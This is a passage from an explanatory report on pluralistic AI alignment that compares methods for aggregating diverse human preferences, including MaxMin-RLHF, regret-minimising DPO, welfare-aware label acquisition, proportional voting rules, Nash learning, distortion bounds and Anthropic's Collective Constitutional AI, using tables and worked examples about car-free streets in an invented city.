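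The second experiment trained Tulu2-7B, using GPT-4 to simulate the raters. When the two groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted the choices of one group with 67% accuracy and those of the other with 70%. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than chance. The table shows how often the second group preferred the trained models to the original Tulu2, for three pairs of groups.

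| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, group outnumbered ten to one | 45% | 46% | 45% |
| Single reward, groups equal in size | 52% | 54% | 53% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 60% | 56% | 56% |

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the clustering on 60 raters, split evenly between two groups, and after four rounds the program had sorted them all correctly. The middle row is therefore the fairest comparison for MaxMin-RLHF, which beats it by 2 to 8 points. The test had only 50 prompts, so chance alone could move each figure by about 7 points. Balancing the groups accounts for about half to four-fifths of the improvement from the top row to the bottom one, and a developer who knows which group each rater belongs to could get that part by reweighting.

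Ramesh and colleagues (2024) pursued a similar aim with Group Robust Preference Optimization (GRPO), which needs no separate reward model. They tested it on GlobalOpinionQA. It is unrelated to the training method, also abbreviated GRPO, that Ali and colleagues compared with DPO.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, changed both steps. Their clustering gives each rater a probability of belonging to each group instead of a fixed place in one. And instead of raising the lowest reward, they reduce the largest regret, where

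regret of a group = group's average reward from a model trained for it alone − its average reward from the shared model

The experiment used GlobalOpinionQA to simulate 1,500 raters: 15% from Britain, 20% from Indonesia, 30% from Mexico and 35% from Pakistan. Each rater answered 32 questions, and each country's answers followed the proportions found in its polls. In the table, zero means that a country did at least as well with the shared model as with its own.

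| Shared model | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO on everyone | 0.78 | 0 | 3.18 | 0 |
| Equal mix of the group models | 2.84 | 2.61 | 3.54 | 0 |
| Smallest worst regret | 0 | 0 | 1.73 | 0 |

The new method nearly halved the largest regret under ordinary DPO without making any other country worse off. The worst-served country under ordinary DPO was Mexico, the second-largest group, so a developer can't assume the smallest group needs the most help.

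### How many comparisons each rater must give

A developer who knows each rater's group can estimate that group's average choices even if every rater made only one comparison. Hidden groups and divisions inside a known group are harder to find. In the table below, raters see one or two prompts about car-free streets, and for each one choose between an answer in favour and one against.

| Population | One prompt: in favour | Two prompts: in favour twice | Against twice | One of each |
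|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone indifferent | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Opposed halves, always consistent | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Opposed halves, consistent 90% of the time | 50% | 41% | 41% | 18% |

A developer needs raters' answers to at least two prompts to tell the three populations apart. The populations differ in the share of raters who gave one answer of each kind, which the developer can calculate only if it recorded who gave which answers.

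An egalitarian developer has to know how an answer's value varies across the population. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everybody with an answer worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. Both are worth 2 on average, but the first is better for the people who would otherwise get 1. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) study several aims that account for such differences. One scores an answer by its average utility minus a multiple of the standard deviation. With a multiple of 0.5, the first answer scores 2 and the second 1.5.

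Ge and colleagues prove that one comparison per person is enough to find the answer with the highest average utility, but not to measure how widely utilities spread around that average. Two comparisons per person reveal the whole distribution of preferences, so a developer could in principle pursue any of these aims. A single comparison also works if raters say whether their preference is strong, because this distinguishes a group of indifferent people from one split into two strongly opposed halves.

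The proofs assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the answer, that everyone's weights have the same overall size, and that the developer can find pairs of answers that differ in any combination of features. Halpern and colleagues point out that without such structure, one comparison does not even reveal average utility. If half the raters strongly prefer A and the other half slightly prefer B, the vote is a tie although A has the higher average utility. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), which argues for maximising the average across types of user, also concludes that a developer needs extra information about the raters to do so.

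The results also concern what could be learned from very large samples. Ge and colleagues observe that recovering the finer details of the distribution takes more raters when each makes only two comparisons than when each answers more questions.

Chidambaram and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, a single choice per rater can reveal opposed groups if raters choose among three answers instead of two. In the car-free streets example with a neutral answer added, half of the raters score the answers in favour, neutral and against at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half do the reverse. Under the Bradley-Terry formula extended to three options, 44% of the population picks each extreme and 12% picks the neutral answer, whereas an indifferent population would pick each answer a third of the time.

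They tested this with three artificial personalities, two of which had exactly opposite preferences. Each simulated rater made a single choice. When raters chose between two options, the resulting models predicted the opposed groups' preferences with 52% and 55% accuracy, hardly better than chance. With three options, accuracy rose to 58% for both groups, still well below the 76% and 77% reached by models trained with the true groups known and plenty of data.

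One of their conditions is that the prompts and answers a rater sees are unrelated to the rater's preferences. PRISM doesn't meet this condition because participants chose their own topics. Randomly assigned prompts, like many of those in Community Alignment, fit it better. Forcing a choice can also hide why raters disagree. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) asks whether a divided vote reflects lasting differences between people, judgements that don't fit a choice between two answers, or both. Letting raters say "neither" or "about the same" would keep some of that information.

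### Buying labels for the people an AI misjudges

All these methods work with whatever ratings a developer has. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, ask whose ratings to buy in the first place. They consider a developer who uses an AI model to guess most people's choices and can afford human labels for only a fifth of the comparisons. The AI reads a written profile of each person, called a persona, and estimates the probability p that the person prefers the first of two answers. The person's true choice, y, is 1 if they prefer the first answer and 0 if they prefer the second. Their utility is

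Uᵢ = 1 − (sum of (p − y)² over person i's comparisons without a human label) / (number of person i's comparisons)

If the AI assigns a probability of 0.9 to a person preferring the first answer, its squared error is 0.01 if they do and 0.81 if they don't. A human label reduces the error on that comparison to zero. Utility here means how accurately the training data record a person's preferences.

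Ding and colleagues then add up everybody's utilities in a way that can favour the badly predicted:

welfare = sum over people of wᵢ × (Uᵢ + ε)^ρ / ρ

The weight wᵢ lets a developer give priority to a chosen group. The curvature ρ sets how much extra attention goes to people with low utility. At ρ = 1 there is none, and the formula is a weighted sum of utilities. The small constant ε keeps the sum in brackets above zero. The method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition, buys labels one at a time, and each time picks the comparison with the highest value of approximately

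expected reduction in error × wᵢ × (Uᵢ + ε)^(ρ − 1)

Ding and colleagues set ε to 0.5 and ρ to −5 in one of their two main settings. The last factor is then 1.2⁻⁶, or 0.335, for a person with a utility of 0.7 and 1.4⁻⁶, or 0.133, for a person with a utility of 0.9, so the first person gets about 2.5 times the priority. Suppose a label would remove an expected error of 0.10 for the first person and 0.20 for the second. The products are 0.033 and 0.027, so the developer asks the first person. At ρ = 1, the developer would ask the second. Doubling the second person's weight would also reverse the choice, because it would raise that person's product to 0.053.

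The developer doesn't know the person's true choice before buying the label, so three larger models estimate it. Suppose the small model gives the first answer a probability of 0.9. If the larger models' average is also 0.9, the expected error is 0.09. If their average is 0.3, the expected error is 0.57. The method mostly selects comparisons on which the small model is confident and the larger models' estimates differ from its own. If all four models are wrong about a person in the same way, the method gives the developer no reason to buy the label.

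### What the labels achieved

The main tests used Roleplay, a collection of synthetic personas with synthetic choices. The table gives average utility, as a percentage, for the African personas. The target group is a randomly chosen tenth of the personas. The bottom row shows what developers could achieve if they knew every true choice in advance.

| Labels bought (20% of comparisons, except first row) | Everyone | Worst-predicted tenth | Target group |
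|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| Random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| Welfare-aware, equal weights, ρ = 1 | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| Welfare-aware, target weight doubled, ρ = −5 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |
| Perfect foresight, target weight doubled, ρ = −5 | 96.7 | 95.1 | 99.6 |

The worst-predicted tenth get most of their gain in the third row, which has no rule favouring badly predicted people, because buying labels where the AI is most wrong already helps the people it is most wrong about. With equal weights, lowering ρ from 1 to −5 raised the worst-predicted tenth by only 0.08 to 0.29 points across the four main collections. One reason is that the personas' utilities are close together. In the table's first row, the formula gives someone at the level of the worst-predicted tenth only about 1.25 times the priority of an average person, compared with 2.5 times in the example.

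Curvature had a larger effect when the target group had double weight. In that case, it raised the worst-predicted tenth by 1.2 to 1.5 points by reducing the target group's share of the labels.

Ding and colleagues next trained Qwen3-4B with DPO on the mixture of human and AI labels, with the target group's weight doubled and ρ at −5. They compared it with a model trained only on AI labels and with one trained only on true choices. With 20% of the labels collected from humans, the model closed 75% to 86% of the gap between those two in predicting people's preferences. The best rival method closed 50% to 59%. The results were similar for personas not in the training data.

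These percentages describe a small absolute difference. The method beat its best rival by 0.3 to 0.5 points, which suggests the whole gap was only a point or two. The choice of whom to favour mattered even less after training. In the two collections where the researchers varied the welfare settings, none of the three measures in the table changed by more than 0.13 points.

In a smaller test, thirteen people ranked four models' written answers by how well they suited a persona. The model with 20% human labels had almost the same average rank as the one trained on all the true choices (2.30 against 2.31), but it came first less often (27% of cases against 38%). The raters worked from a written description of a person, who could not confirm or dispute their judgments.

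The researchers simulated buying labels by hiding existing ones and revealing those that each method chose. They also used OpinionQA, which contains real people's answers, but only to test which labels to buy. They trained no model on it, so the 75% to 86% result comes entirely from synthetic personas.

The measure also differs from an opinion gap. A model could predict perfectly that residents of the old town want more car-free streets, yet give answers that favor fewer. Its prediction error would be zero despite a large opinion gap. Prediction error can also be high when the opinion gap is small, if a person's views are close to the model's but their profile suggests otherwise. A developer using this method therefore can't rely on OpinionQA's gaps to decide whose labels to buy. They would have to test how well the model predicts each person's choices, then measure the opinion gap again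 after training.

### Objections to worst-off rules

A strict worst-off rule ignores how many people are in the worst-served group and how much everyone else gives up. If one answer is worth 0.9 to 99% of people and 0.3 to the other 1%, and a second answer is worth 0.35 to everyone, the rule picks the second. Compared with the first answer, 99% of people lose 0.55 each and the other 1% gain 0.05 each. A tiny group that hardly any answer would please could therefore decide how a model treats everyone.

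Softer rules address much of this objection. With equal weights and ε at 0.5, the formula from Ding and colleagues ranks the first answer higher until ρ falls below about −76. They prove that when ρ is low enough, their method produces the strict worst-off allocation whatever the weights, so a moderate value is a compromise. A developer can also set a floor for each group and maximise the average once every group has reached its floor. Ding and colleagues show that maximising the average alone can leave a group below its floor even when the budget would allow every group to reach its own. If the groups don't overlap and the floors are achievable together, some set of weights meets them all. A floor protects an outlying group while limiting its demands, but somebody has to decide how high to set it.

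Noise is a harder problem than size. Someone who chooses at random has a utility of 0.75 even if the AI correctly gives every answer a probability of 0.5, while someone who is consistent 95% of the time can reach 0.95. At ρ = −5, the random chooser gets about 2.5 times the priority of the consistent one, and each label bought from them records a random choice as a firm preference. Ghafouri and colleagues found some raters to be very inconsistent, so a developer should ask people a few questions twice before concluding from a low score that the AI neglects them.

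The result also depends on how the developer divides people into groups. Someone has to define known groups, while the program infers hidden groups from the largest differences in the data. In Community Alignment, raters differed most over paragraphs and lists, so the worst-served group might be people who prefer paragraphs. If the developer allows for only two groups, the program merges a third with whichever it resembles more, and the third gets no protection of its own. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that preferences probably form a continuum, but reply that economists and psychologists often approximate one with a few types. Halpern and colleagues describe an alternative that fits a small set of reward models without clustering people. The models' combined choices match the population's, so if 30% of people prefer an answer, models with about 30% of the weight rank it higher.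 This preserves disagreement, but the developer no longer has named groups whose welfare they could compare.

Comparing rewards across groups may not make sense. Adding 5 points to every score in one group's reward model leaves all its predictions unchanged, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the differences between scores. But this change could stop MaxMin-RLHF from treating that group as the worst off. Regret avoids this problem because it subtracts one of the group's average rewards from another, so the extra points cancel.

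Regret does not solve the problem of scale. If a group picks its favourite answer 90% of the time, that answer's lead is 2.2 points. If a group picks its favourite 60% of the time, the lead is 0.4, so losing the favourite counts more than five times as much for the first group. Members of the first group may care more, or they may only agree with one another more. Prediction error has the same scale for everyone, but it doesn't measure how well the model serves them.

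A developer can at least check whether different measures identify the same group as worst served. They did not in the GlobalOpinionQA test by Chidambaram and colleagues. Under ordinary DPO, regret was largest for Mexico, yet the model predicted Mexican raters' choices with 75% accuracy, tied with Pakistan for the highest of the four countries. Accuracy was lowest for British raters, at 68%, but their regret was only a quarter of Mexico's.

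## A voting rule that gives each opinion its share

Rules that protect the worst-served group do not aim to give each opinion its share of a model's answers. Ordinary preference training does not give each opinion its share either, even when the raters perfectly represent the population. In the invented city, 40% of residents want fewer car-free streets (L), 28% want the present number (M) and 32% want more (R). What a model learns from these residents' comparisons depends on the voting rule built into the training method.

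### The Borda rule inside reward training

Reward models trained on comparisons rank answers by the Borda rule, which means by how often people prefer each answer to a randomly drawn alternative. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof for an ideal case with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can score every answer independently. The Bradley-Terry formula fits best when, for every answer y,

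share of its contests that y wins = average over alternatives z of σ( r(y) − r(z) )

The left side is y's Borda score, and the right side is the share of wins that the rewards predict. Because the right side increases with r(y) and every answer faces the same pool of alternatives, an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the equation in a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments.

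Suppose the city's L and R supporters all rank M second, and M supporters split evenly between L and R. The table shows how often each answer wins.

| Answer | Against L | Against M | Against R | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | – | 40% | 54% | 47% |
| M | 60% | – | 68% | 64% |
| R | 46% | 32% | – | 39% |

M, the Condorcet winner, also has the highest Borda score.

The Borda rule doesn't always pick the majority's choice. Suppose 55% of raters prefer an answer against car-free streets to one in favour. The developer then adds a clumsier version of the answer in favour, which every rater likes less than the original. The answer against wins 55% of the time against each of the other two. The original answer in favour wins 45% of the time against the opposing answer and every time against the clumsier version, an average of 72.5%, so it now gets the highest reward. Halpern and colleagues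 point out that language models often produce such near-copies. They describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but a developer must first decide how to measure closeness.

### How 51% becomes 100%

Training then turns these rewards into probabilities, and this step can reduce the probability of a minority's preferred answer to zero. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, give an example with two nearly tied answers. If 51% of people prefer the first answer and nothing keeps the model near its starting point, the model always gives that answer. It would always give the second if just two people in a hundred switched their preference from the first to the second.

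The drift penalty reduces this effect. A 51% vote gives the first answer a lead of only 0.04 points. If the starting model gives both answers equally often, the trained model gives the first one 51% of the time with β at 1, 60% with β at 0.1 and 98% with β at 0.01. Keeping only the majority's label for each pair removes this protection.

In the city, M's reward is 0.47 points higher than L's and 0.69 higher than R's. The model discussed earlier answered L 70% of the time, M 20% and R 10%, which gave it an opinion gap of 0.30 from the whole city. After ideal training on a perfect sample of residents, with β at 0.1, it would answer M 97% of the time, and its opinion gap would more than double to 0.69.

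### Why comparisons hide first choices

Kim and colleagues propose a standard called population-proportional alignment. For each answer, they divide the probability that the model gives it by the share of people who rank it first. The lowest of these ratios is the model's score. A score of 1 means every opinion gets exactly its share, and 0 means some opinion with supporters never appears, as when a model always answers M.

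A developer can always score 1 by drawing a person at random and giving that person's favourite answer. Social choice theorists call this method random dictatorship, though "random ballot" describes it better. It requires people's first choices, which pairwise results do not determine. Kim and colleagues prove this with two populations that have the same pairwise results but different first choices.

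| Ranking | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| B, then A, then C | 1/3 | 0 |
| C, then A, then B | 1/3 | 0 |
| C, then B, then A | 0 | 1/3 |

In both populations, A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, each by two to one. But B is the first choice of a third of the first population and of nobody in the second. A method that uses only the pairwise results must treat the two populations identically, so it can't match the first-choice shares in both.

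The problem grows with the number of answers. If every pairwise contest is a tie, a developer has no reason to favour any answer and can only give them all equally often. Yet half the population may rank one answer first while the other half ranks it last. With 20 answers, that answer makes up 5% of the replies when its fair share is 50%, so the ratio of actual to fair share is 0.1. Kim and colleagues show that no method based on pairwise results can guarantee a ratio above 2 divided by the number of answers.

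### Using each answer's worst result

Comparisons do set an upper limit on each first-choice share. Everyone whose favourite is L picks L in every contest, so L's share of first choices can't exceed its share of the vote in its worst contest. Kim and colleagues call this limit u and make each answer's probability proportional to it:

probability of answer i = uᵢ / (sum of all the u's)

The limits for L, M and R are 0.40, 0.60 and 0.32, which add up to 1.32. The model therefore answers L 30% of the time, M 45% and R 24%. The rule guarantees every answer at least 1/1.32, or 76%, of its share. L and R get exactly that, while M gets 162% of its share.

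M benefits because it is a compromise. Its worst contest is against L, where it wins 60% of the vote, made up of the 28% who rank it first and the 32% who want more car-free streets but prefer M to a cut. The comparisons don't distinguish between these two groups, so a city where 60% of residents ranked M first, 40% ranked L first and nobody ranked R first could produce exactly the same results. M's first-choice share could be anything from 28% to 60%, and the rule gives M a share near the middle of that range.

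Some residents may welcome this. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the standard counts only first choices. M is the second choice of everyone who doesn't rank it first. On average, the rule's answers are 0.87 steps from residents' own, compared with 0.92 for exact population matching and 0.72 for always answering M.

A developer can do better by using the order of the answers, but only if the assumption behind the median voter theorem holds. In that case, everyone who prefers L to M has L as their favourite, and everyone who prefers R to M has R. The comparisons then give the exact shares: 40% for L, 32% for R and the remaining 28% for M. This works for any number of ordered answers.

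Near-copies are a more serious weakness. If the developer adds a second version of L that residents like equally well, each version has a limit of 0.40. Together they get 47% of the model's answers, up from 30%, although nobody's opinion has changed. Under a random ballot, adding the second version wouldn't change L's combined share, since L's supporters would divide between the two versions.

In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) chooses a voting rule partly because it resists near-copies. In this system, a jury of reward models, each fitted to one person, ranks several candidate answers to a prompt and votes on them. The main rule is instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the answer with the fewest first choices. Tests with simulated people found that the choice of rule can substantially change the outcome, as it does in the city.

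| Rule | L | M | R | Opinion gap from the city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most first choices, or instant runoff | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.60 |
| Borda rule, or the Condorcet winner | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.72 |
| Worst-result rule | 30% | 45% | 24% | 0.17 |
| Random ballot | 40% | 28% | 32% | 0 |

### Protection against strategic voting

Giving each opinion its share also limits what a group can gain by lying. Kim and colleagues define population-bounded manipulability as a cap on how probable a group can make its favourite by misreporting its other preferences. The cap must rise linearly with the group's size and reach 100% only if the group is the whole population.

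The Borda rule has no such cap. In one of their examples, 45% of people rank B first and A second, and A wins. If this group falsely ranks A last, B's probability of winning rises from 0 to 100%. Under the worst-result rule, a group of this size could never raise its favourite's probability above 72.5%, and the limit is usually much lower.

L's supporters in the city could raise L from 30% to 35% by pretending to prefer R to M. But this would also raise R, the answer they like least, from 24% to 40%. Paid raters who judge unrelated prompts have little reason to coordinate like this. Manipulation is a more realistic concern when anyone can submit feedback, because a campaign could recruit people to vote together.

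### Proportional shares or the majority's choice

No rule can both give every opinion some of its share and always choose a Condorcet winner. Kim and colleagues prove this with only two answers. If 51% of people prefer the first, it is the Condorcet winner, so a rule that always chooses the Condorcet winner never chooses the second, even though 49% of people prefer it.

A developer can compromise between the two aims. Kim and colleagues multiply each uᵢ by exp(k × uᵢ) before calculating the probabilities. They call k β, but this report uses k to avoid confusion with the drift penalty. Setting k to 0 gives the worst-result rule. Raising k to 5 increases M's share in the city from 45% to 73%, and a very large k makes the model answer M every time.

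They tested the trade-off on rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people, and then on the small language model Qwen2.5-3B. The language-model tests used simulated preferences among ten colours, between simple and expert explanations, and between friendly and unfriendly replies. In the last two tests, 80% of the simulated people preferred one kind of answer and 20% preferred the other. The win rate is how often people prefer the method's choice to a random film or, in the language-model tests, to the untrained model's answer.

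| Test | Method | Win rate | Proportionality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Worst-result rule | 60% | 0.49 |
| Films | RLHF without a drift penalty | 78% | 0 |
| Colours | Worst-result rule | 62% | 0.09 |
| Colours | DPO | 86% | 0 |
| Expertise | Worst-result rule | 76% | 0.14 |
| Expertise | DPO | 77% | 0.13 |
| Friendliness | Worst-result rule | 84% | 0.50 |
| Friendliness | DPO | 85% | 0.38 |

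The film results support the theory. Every film got at least 49% of its share, well above 10%, the most any method can guarantee with 20 options. Raising k moved the results steadily towards those of RLHF. Proportionality lowered the win rate by 18 points, but it will always lower a score that rewards popular choices.

The language-model results are much weaker. With only two kinds of answer, the rule should in theory score 1, but the trained models reached 0.14 and 0.50. If the minority was the group that lost out, its preferred kind of answer appeared about 3% and 10% of the time instead of 20%. Kim and colleagues attribute some of the blurring to mistakes GPT-4.1 made when sorting the answers into kinds. They describe the results as initial evidence and say measuring proportionality in language models remains an open problem.

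The comparison with DPO also leaves out the obvious alternative of raising the drift penalty, β. The experiments set β at 0.1 for colours and 0.01 for the other tests, and at these values small majorities become large ones. With β at 1 and a starting model that gives all three answers equally often, ideal DPO would give the city 29% L, 47% M and 24% R, almost the same as the worst-result rule. This match depends on the starting model, so it isn't guaranteed. Still, running DPO with a larger β would show how much of the benefit requires a new method.

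### Adding the survey's shares

People state their first choice directly in surveys, so surveys could supply the shares that can't be read from comparisons. A developer with the city's survey could aim for 40/28/32 without estimating it. The comparisons would serve as a check, because an opinion's survey share should not exceed its answer's worst result. If R had 32% in the survey but its answer won only 20% of the vote against M, either the raters would differ from the survey's respondents or the answer would express R badly.

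The main obstacle is that chatbot replies differ from survey options. A reply might recommend keeping the present number of car-free streets while making a good case for more, and someone has to decide whether to count it as M or R. People also don't always prefer replies that share their opinion, so R's share of preferred replies may differ from its 32% share of opinions.

People may not have a single favourite. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, consider people who judge an automated decision rule by several priorities at once. They question whether such people can always choose decisively between two options, and whether their choices are enough to show how they want the rule to behave. For instance, someone might pick M in every comparison and still dislike a model that only ever argued for M.

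The method in *No Preference Left Behind* avoids part of the problem because it uses the survey only to estimate how often each position appears. Another option is to ask raters for their favourite among several replies, as Community Alignment does. This measures first choices among real replies, but most of Community Alignment's shared prompts have few raters. With ten raters, an estimated share of 30% has a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

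### Several reward models instead of one

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes the alternative to clustering raters mentioned earlier, a weighted set of reward models whose combined choices match the population's. The paper calls such a set pairwise calibrated. In the city example, reward models with 60% of the weight should prefer M to L.

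A small set can come close. If a developer could copy the preferences of 25 people drawn at random, the expected squared error would be at most 0.01, or a typical error of 10 percentage points on each pair. Halving the squared error takes about twice as many models. But nobody observes a person's complete preferences, and the researchers prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general. Their method instead adds reward models one at a time, training each on the remaining errors. The resulting sets had lower calibration error than the best possible single reward model.

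Calibration still doesn't recover first-choice shares. Two sets of reward models can both reproduce the city's comparisons perfectly, even if the models that rank M first have 28% of the weight in one set and 60% in the other. If the developer trains a language model on each reward model and picks one at random for each conversation, the first set produces M 28% of the time and the second 60%. The researchers accept this limit and aim for any calibrated set rather than the true mix of opinions.

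They also show that a developer can remove the reward models that disagree most with the population and keep the set nearly calibrated. This could exclude dangerous views, but it could also exclude a harmless minority whose views are unusual on many subjects, because the test measures only how often a reward model disagrees with other people.

### Whether a random answer is fair

Random ballots treat people equally in the sense that each person has the same chance of deciding the answer. They also give nobody a reason to misreport their favourite. People accept lotteries for things that are scarce and can't be divided, such as places at an oversubscribed school, but a chatbot's answers aren't scarce. A chatbot can present all three positions in one reply or let users choose, and Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues list both as uses for their set of reward models.

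The argument for a lottery is stronger when a model has to make one choice for many people. Suppose residents ask an AI agent to give a shared monthly fund to one of three local causes. Always choosing the most popular cause would give the other causes nothing, while a random ballot would divide the money roughly in proportion to their support over several years. A fixed rotation would achieve those proportions more reliably, so even here the method is fair because of the shares it produces, not because it is random.

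Lotteries also guarantee rare opinions a share of the answers. If 1% of people favour a dangerous piece of medical advice, a random ballot would give that advice in about 10,000 of every million conversations. A developer would have to exclude such answers before the draw, and so decide which opinions are eligible.

### Average welfare instead of shares

Some developers may care less about shares than about how well the model serves people on average. Nash learning from human feedback has the strongest known guarantee for this aim. It treats training as a game between two models, each defined by how often it gives each answer. A model's score is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers its answer to its opponent's. The goal of training is an equilibrium, a mix of answers that no other mix beats.

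Without a drift penalty, Nash learning's equilibrium is to give the Condorcet winner every time if there is one, so it also answers M in the city. It gives several answers only when majorities form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In the film test, Nash learning had a win rate of 77% and a proportionality score of 0.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure welfare by giving each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer. They define distortion as

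distortion = highest achievable average utility / average utility under the trained model

and look for the worst case. Some loss is unavoidable even with unlimited raters. Suppose 20% of people value answer A at 1 and all others at 0, while 80% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. If people choose by the Bradley-Terry formula and utilities count five times in it, every contest is almost exactly a tie. Yet A is worth 0.20 on average and the others 0.08. Someone who sees only the results has no way to find A.

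The size of the loss depends on s, the number by which the formula multiplies utilities. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning's worst-case distortion is

(s/2) × (1 + e⁻ˢ) / (1 − e⁻ˢ)

and that no method can guarantee less with one comparison per person. The proof uses the fact that the equilibrium at least ties with the mix of answers that has the highest average utility. The S-shaped curve that converts utilities into votes lies between two straight lines, so a tie in votes limits how far apart the two average utilities can be. For RLHF without a drift penalty, the proof needs this step twice, and the limit it gives is the square of the one above.

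| s | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Worst case, Nash learning | Upper limit, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |

The guarantee gets worse as people choose more reliably. People who sometimes pick the option they like less do so less often when their preference is strong, so their mistakes reveal how strongly they feel. This information is lost when people always pick their favourite, because their choices then reveal only how they rank the options.

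With a drift penalty, Nash learning keeps its guarantee, but RLHF's worst case can grow exponentially with s. The bad cases arise when most comparisons involve an answer that the starting model almost never gives. The reward model then fits that answer well and misjudges the answers the language model can use. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether RLHF does this badly when the candidate answers come from the starting model, as they often do. These results cover only worst cases, so they don't show that Nash learning would serve an ordinary population better.

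A model can do well on average and still serve some groups badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) show in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that Nash learning's guarantee for the whole population doesn't extend to groups within it. Their method adapts the mix of answers to the groups a user belongs to. It gives every group on a list that same guarantee, even when the groups overlap, and still needs only one comparison per person.

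In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08 with this method and 1.28 with Nash learning. The number of comparisons required grows slowly with the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. If that group is 1% of the population, the method needs about ten times as many raters in total as it would if the group were 10%. The developer must also choose the groups in advance and know which group each user belongs to when the model answers.

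## Public input turned into written rules

People can vote on rules as well as on answers. In constitutional AI, an AI model makes many of the comparisons between answers, using a written list of principles called a constitution. One model writes two answers to a prompt, usually one meant to provoke a harmful reply. A second model picks the answer that better fits a principle drawn at random from the list. These choices train a reward model as human raters' choices would.

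*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that written principles make a model's values easier to debate than RLHF does, because the public can read them but can't easily interpret crowdworkers' choices. The public can also help write the principles, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried this in different ways.

### How Anthropic's participants wrote a constitution

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked 1,002 American adults to "help us pick rules for our AI chatbot". The sample matched the adult population on age, gender, income and geography, but not on race, which the survey company's tools didn't cover. Participants had to have read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter attracted many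 junk responses. About four in ten Americans had not heard of ChatGPT in March 2023, so the filter excluded many people a model might affect.

Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that a constitution could not fulfil, such as keeping up with current events, which left 275 statements.

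Polis looks for groups of people who vote alike, without using their demographics. It treats each person's votes as a row of numbers and finds the two combinations of statements on which people differ most. These become the axes of a map on which people with similar votes are close together. A clustering program places a few centres on the map, assigns everyone to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its members, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The program found two groups, of 708 and 386 people. Their total of 1,094 is more than the 1,002 participants reported, and the paper does not explain the difference.

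The researchers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus. With two groups, the formula is

group-aware consensus = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

The table applies it to three invented statements, with 65% of participants in group A and 35% in group B, about the same split as in the experiment.

| The AI should... | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone | Group-aware consensus |
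|---|---|---|---|---|
| encourage people to drive less | 95% | 40% | 76% | 0.38 |
| keep its answers short | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.56 |
| say when it is unsure | 88% | 84% | 87% | 0.74 |

The statement about driving has slightly more support overall than the one about short answers, but it scores much lower because most of group B doesn't agree with it.

In the real vote, the lowest-scoring statement included in the constitution scored 0.723. If both groups support a statement equally, each needs 85% agreement to reach that score. If one group is unanimous, the other needs 72%. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls the process a kind of majority rule, which understates how much agreement it required. But the formula protects only minorities that form a separate group on the map. If 10% of each group reject a statement that everyone else supports, it scores 0.81 and is included.

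The number of groups also matters. Suppose one statement has 70% support in group A and 95% in group B, and another has 95% and 72%. The second wins by 0.68 to 0.67. If the program splits group B into two halves with identical opinions, group B's support is multiplied in twice, and the first statement wins by 0.63 to 0.49.

### From votes to principles

Huang and colleagues arrived at the threshold of 0.723 by taking the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. They did not base it on a view about how much support a rule should have. They wanted the two constitutions to be comparable and feared that a much longer or shorter one would disrupt training. If the company's constitution had been longer, the public one would therefore have included more divisive statements.

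The median score was 0.70, so many statements were close to the cutoff. The 275 statements received at most about 139 votes each on average, of which the smaller group would have cast about 49. With 49 votes, 85% support has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so some statements were probably included or excluded by chance.

The researchers then merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions for comparing answers, which produced 75 principles. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." Three people merged the statements independently and settled their differences by consensus.

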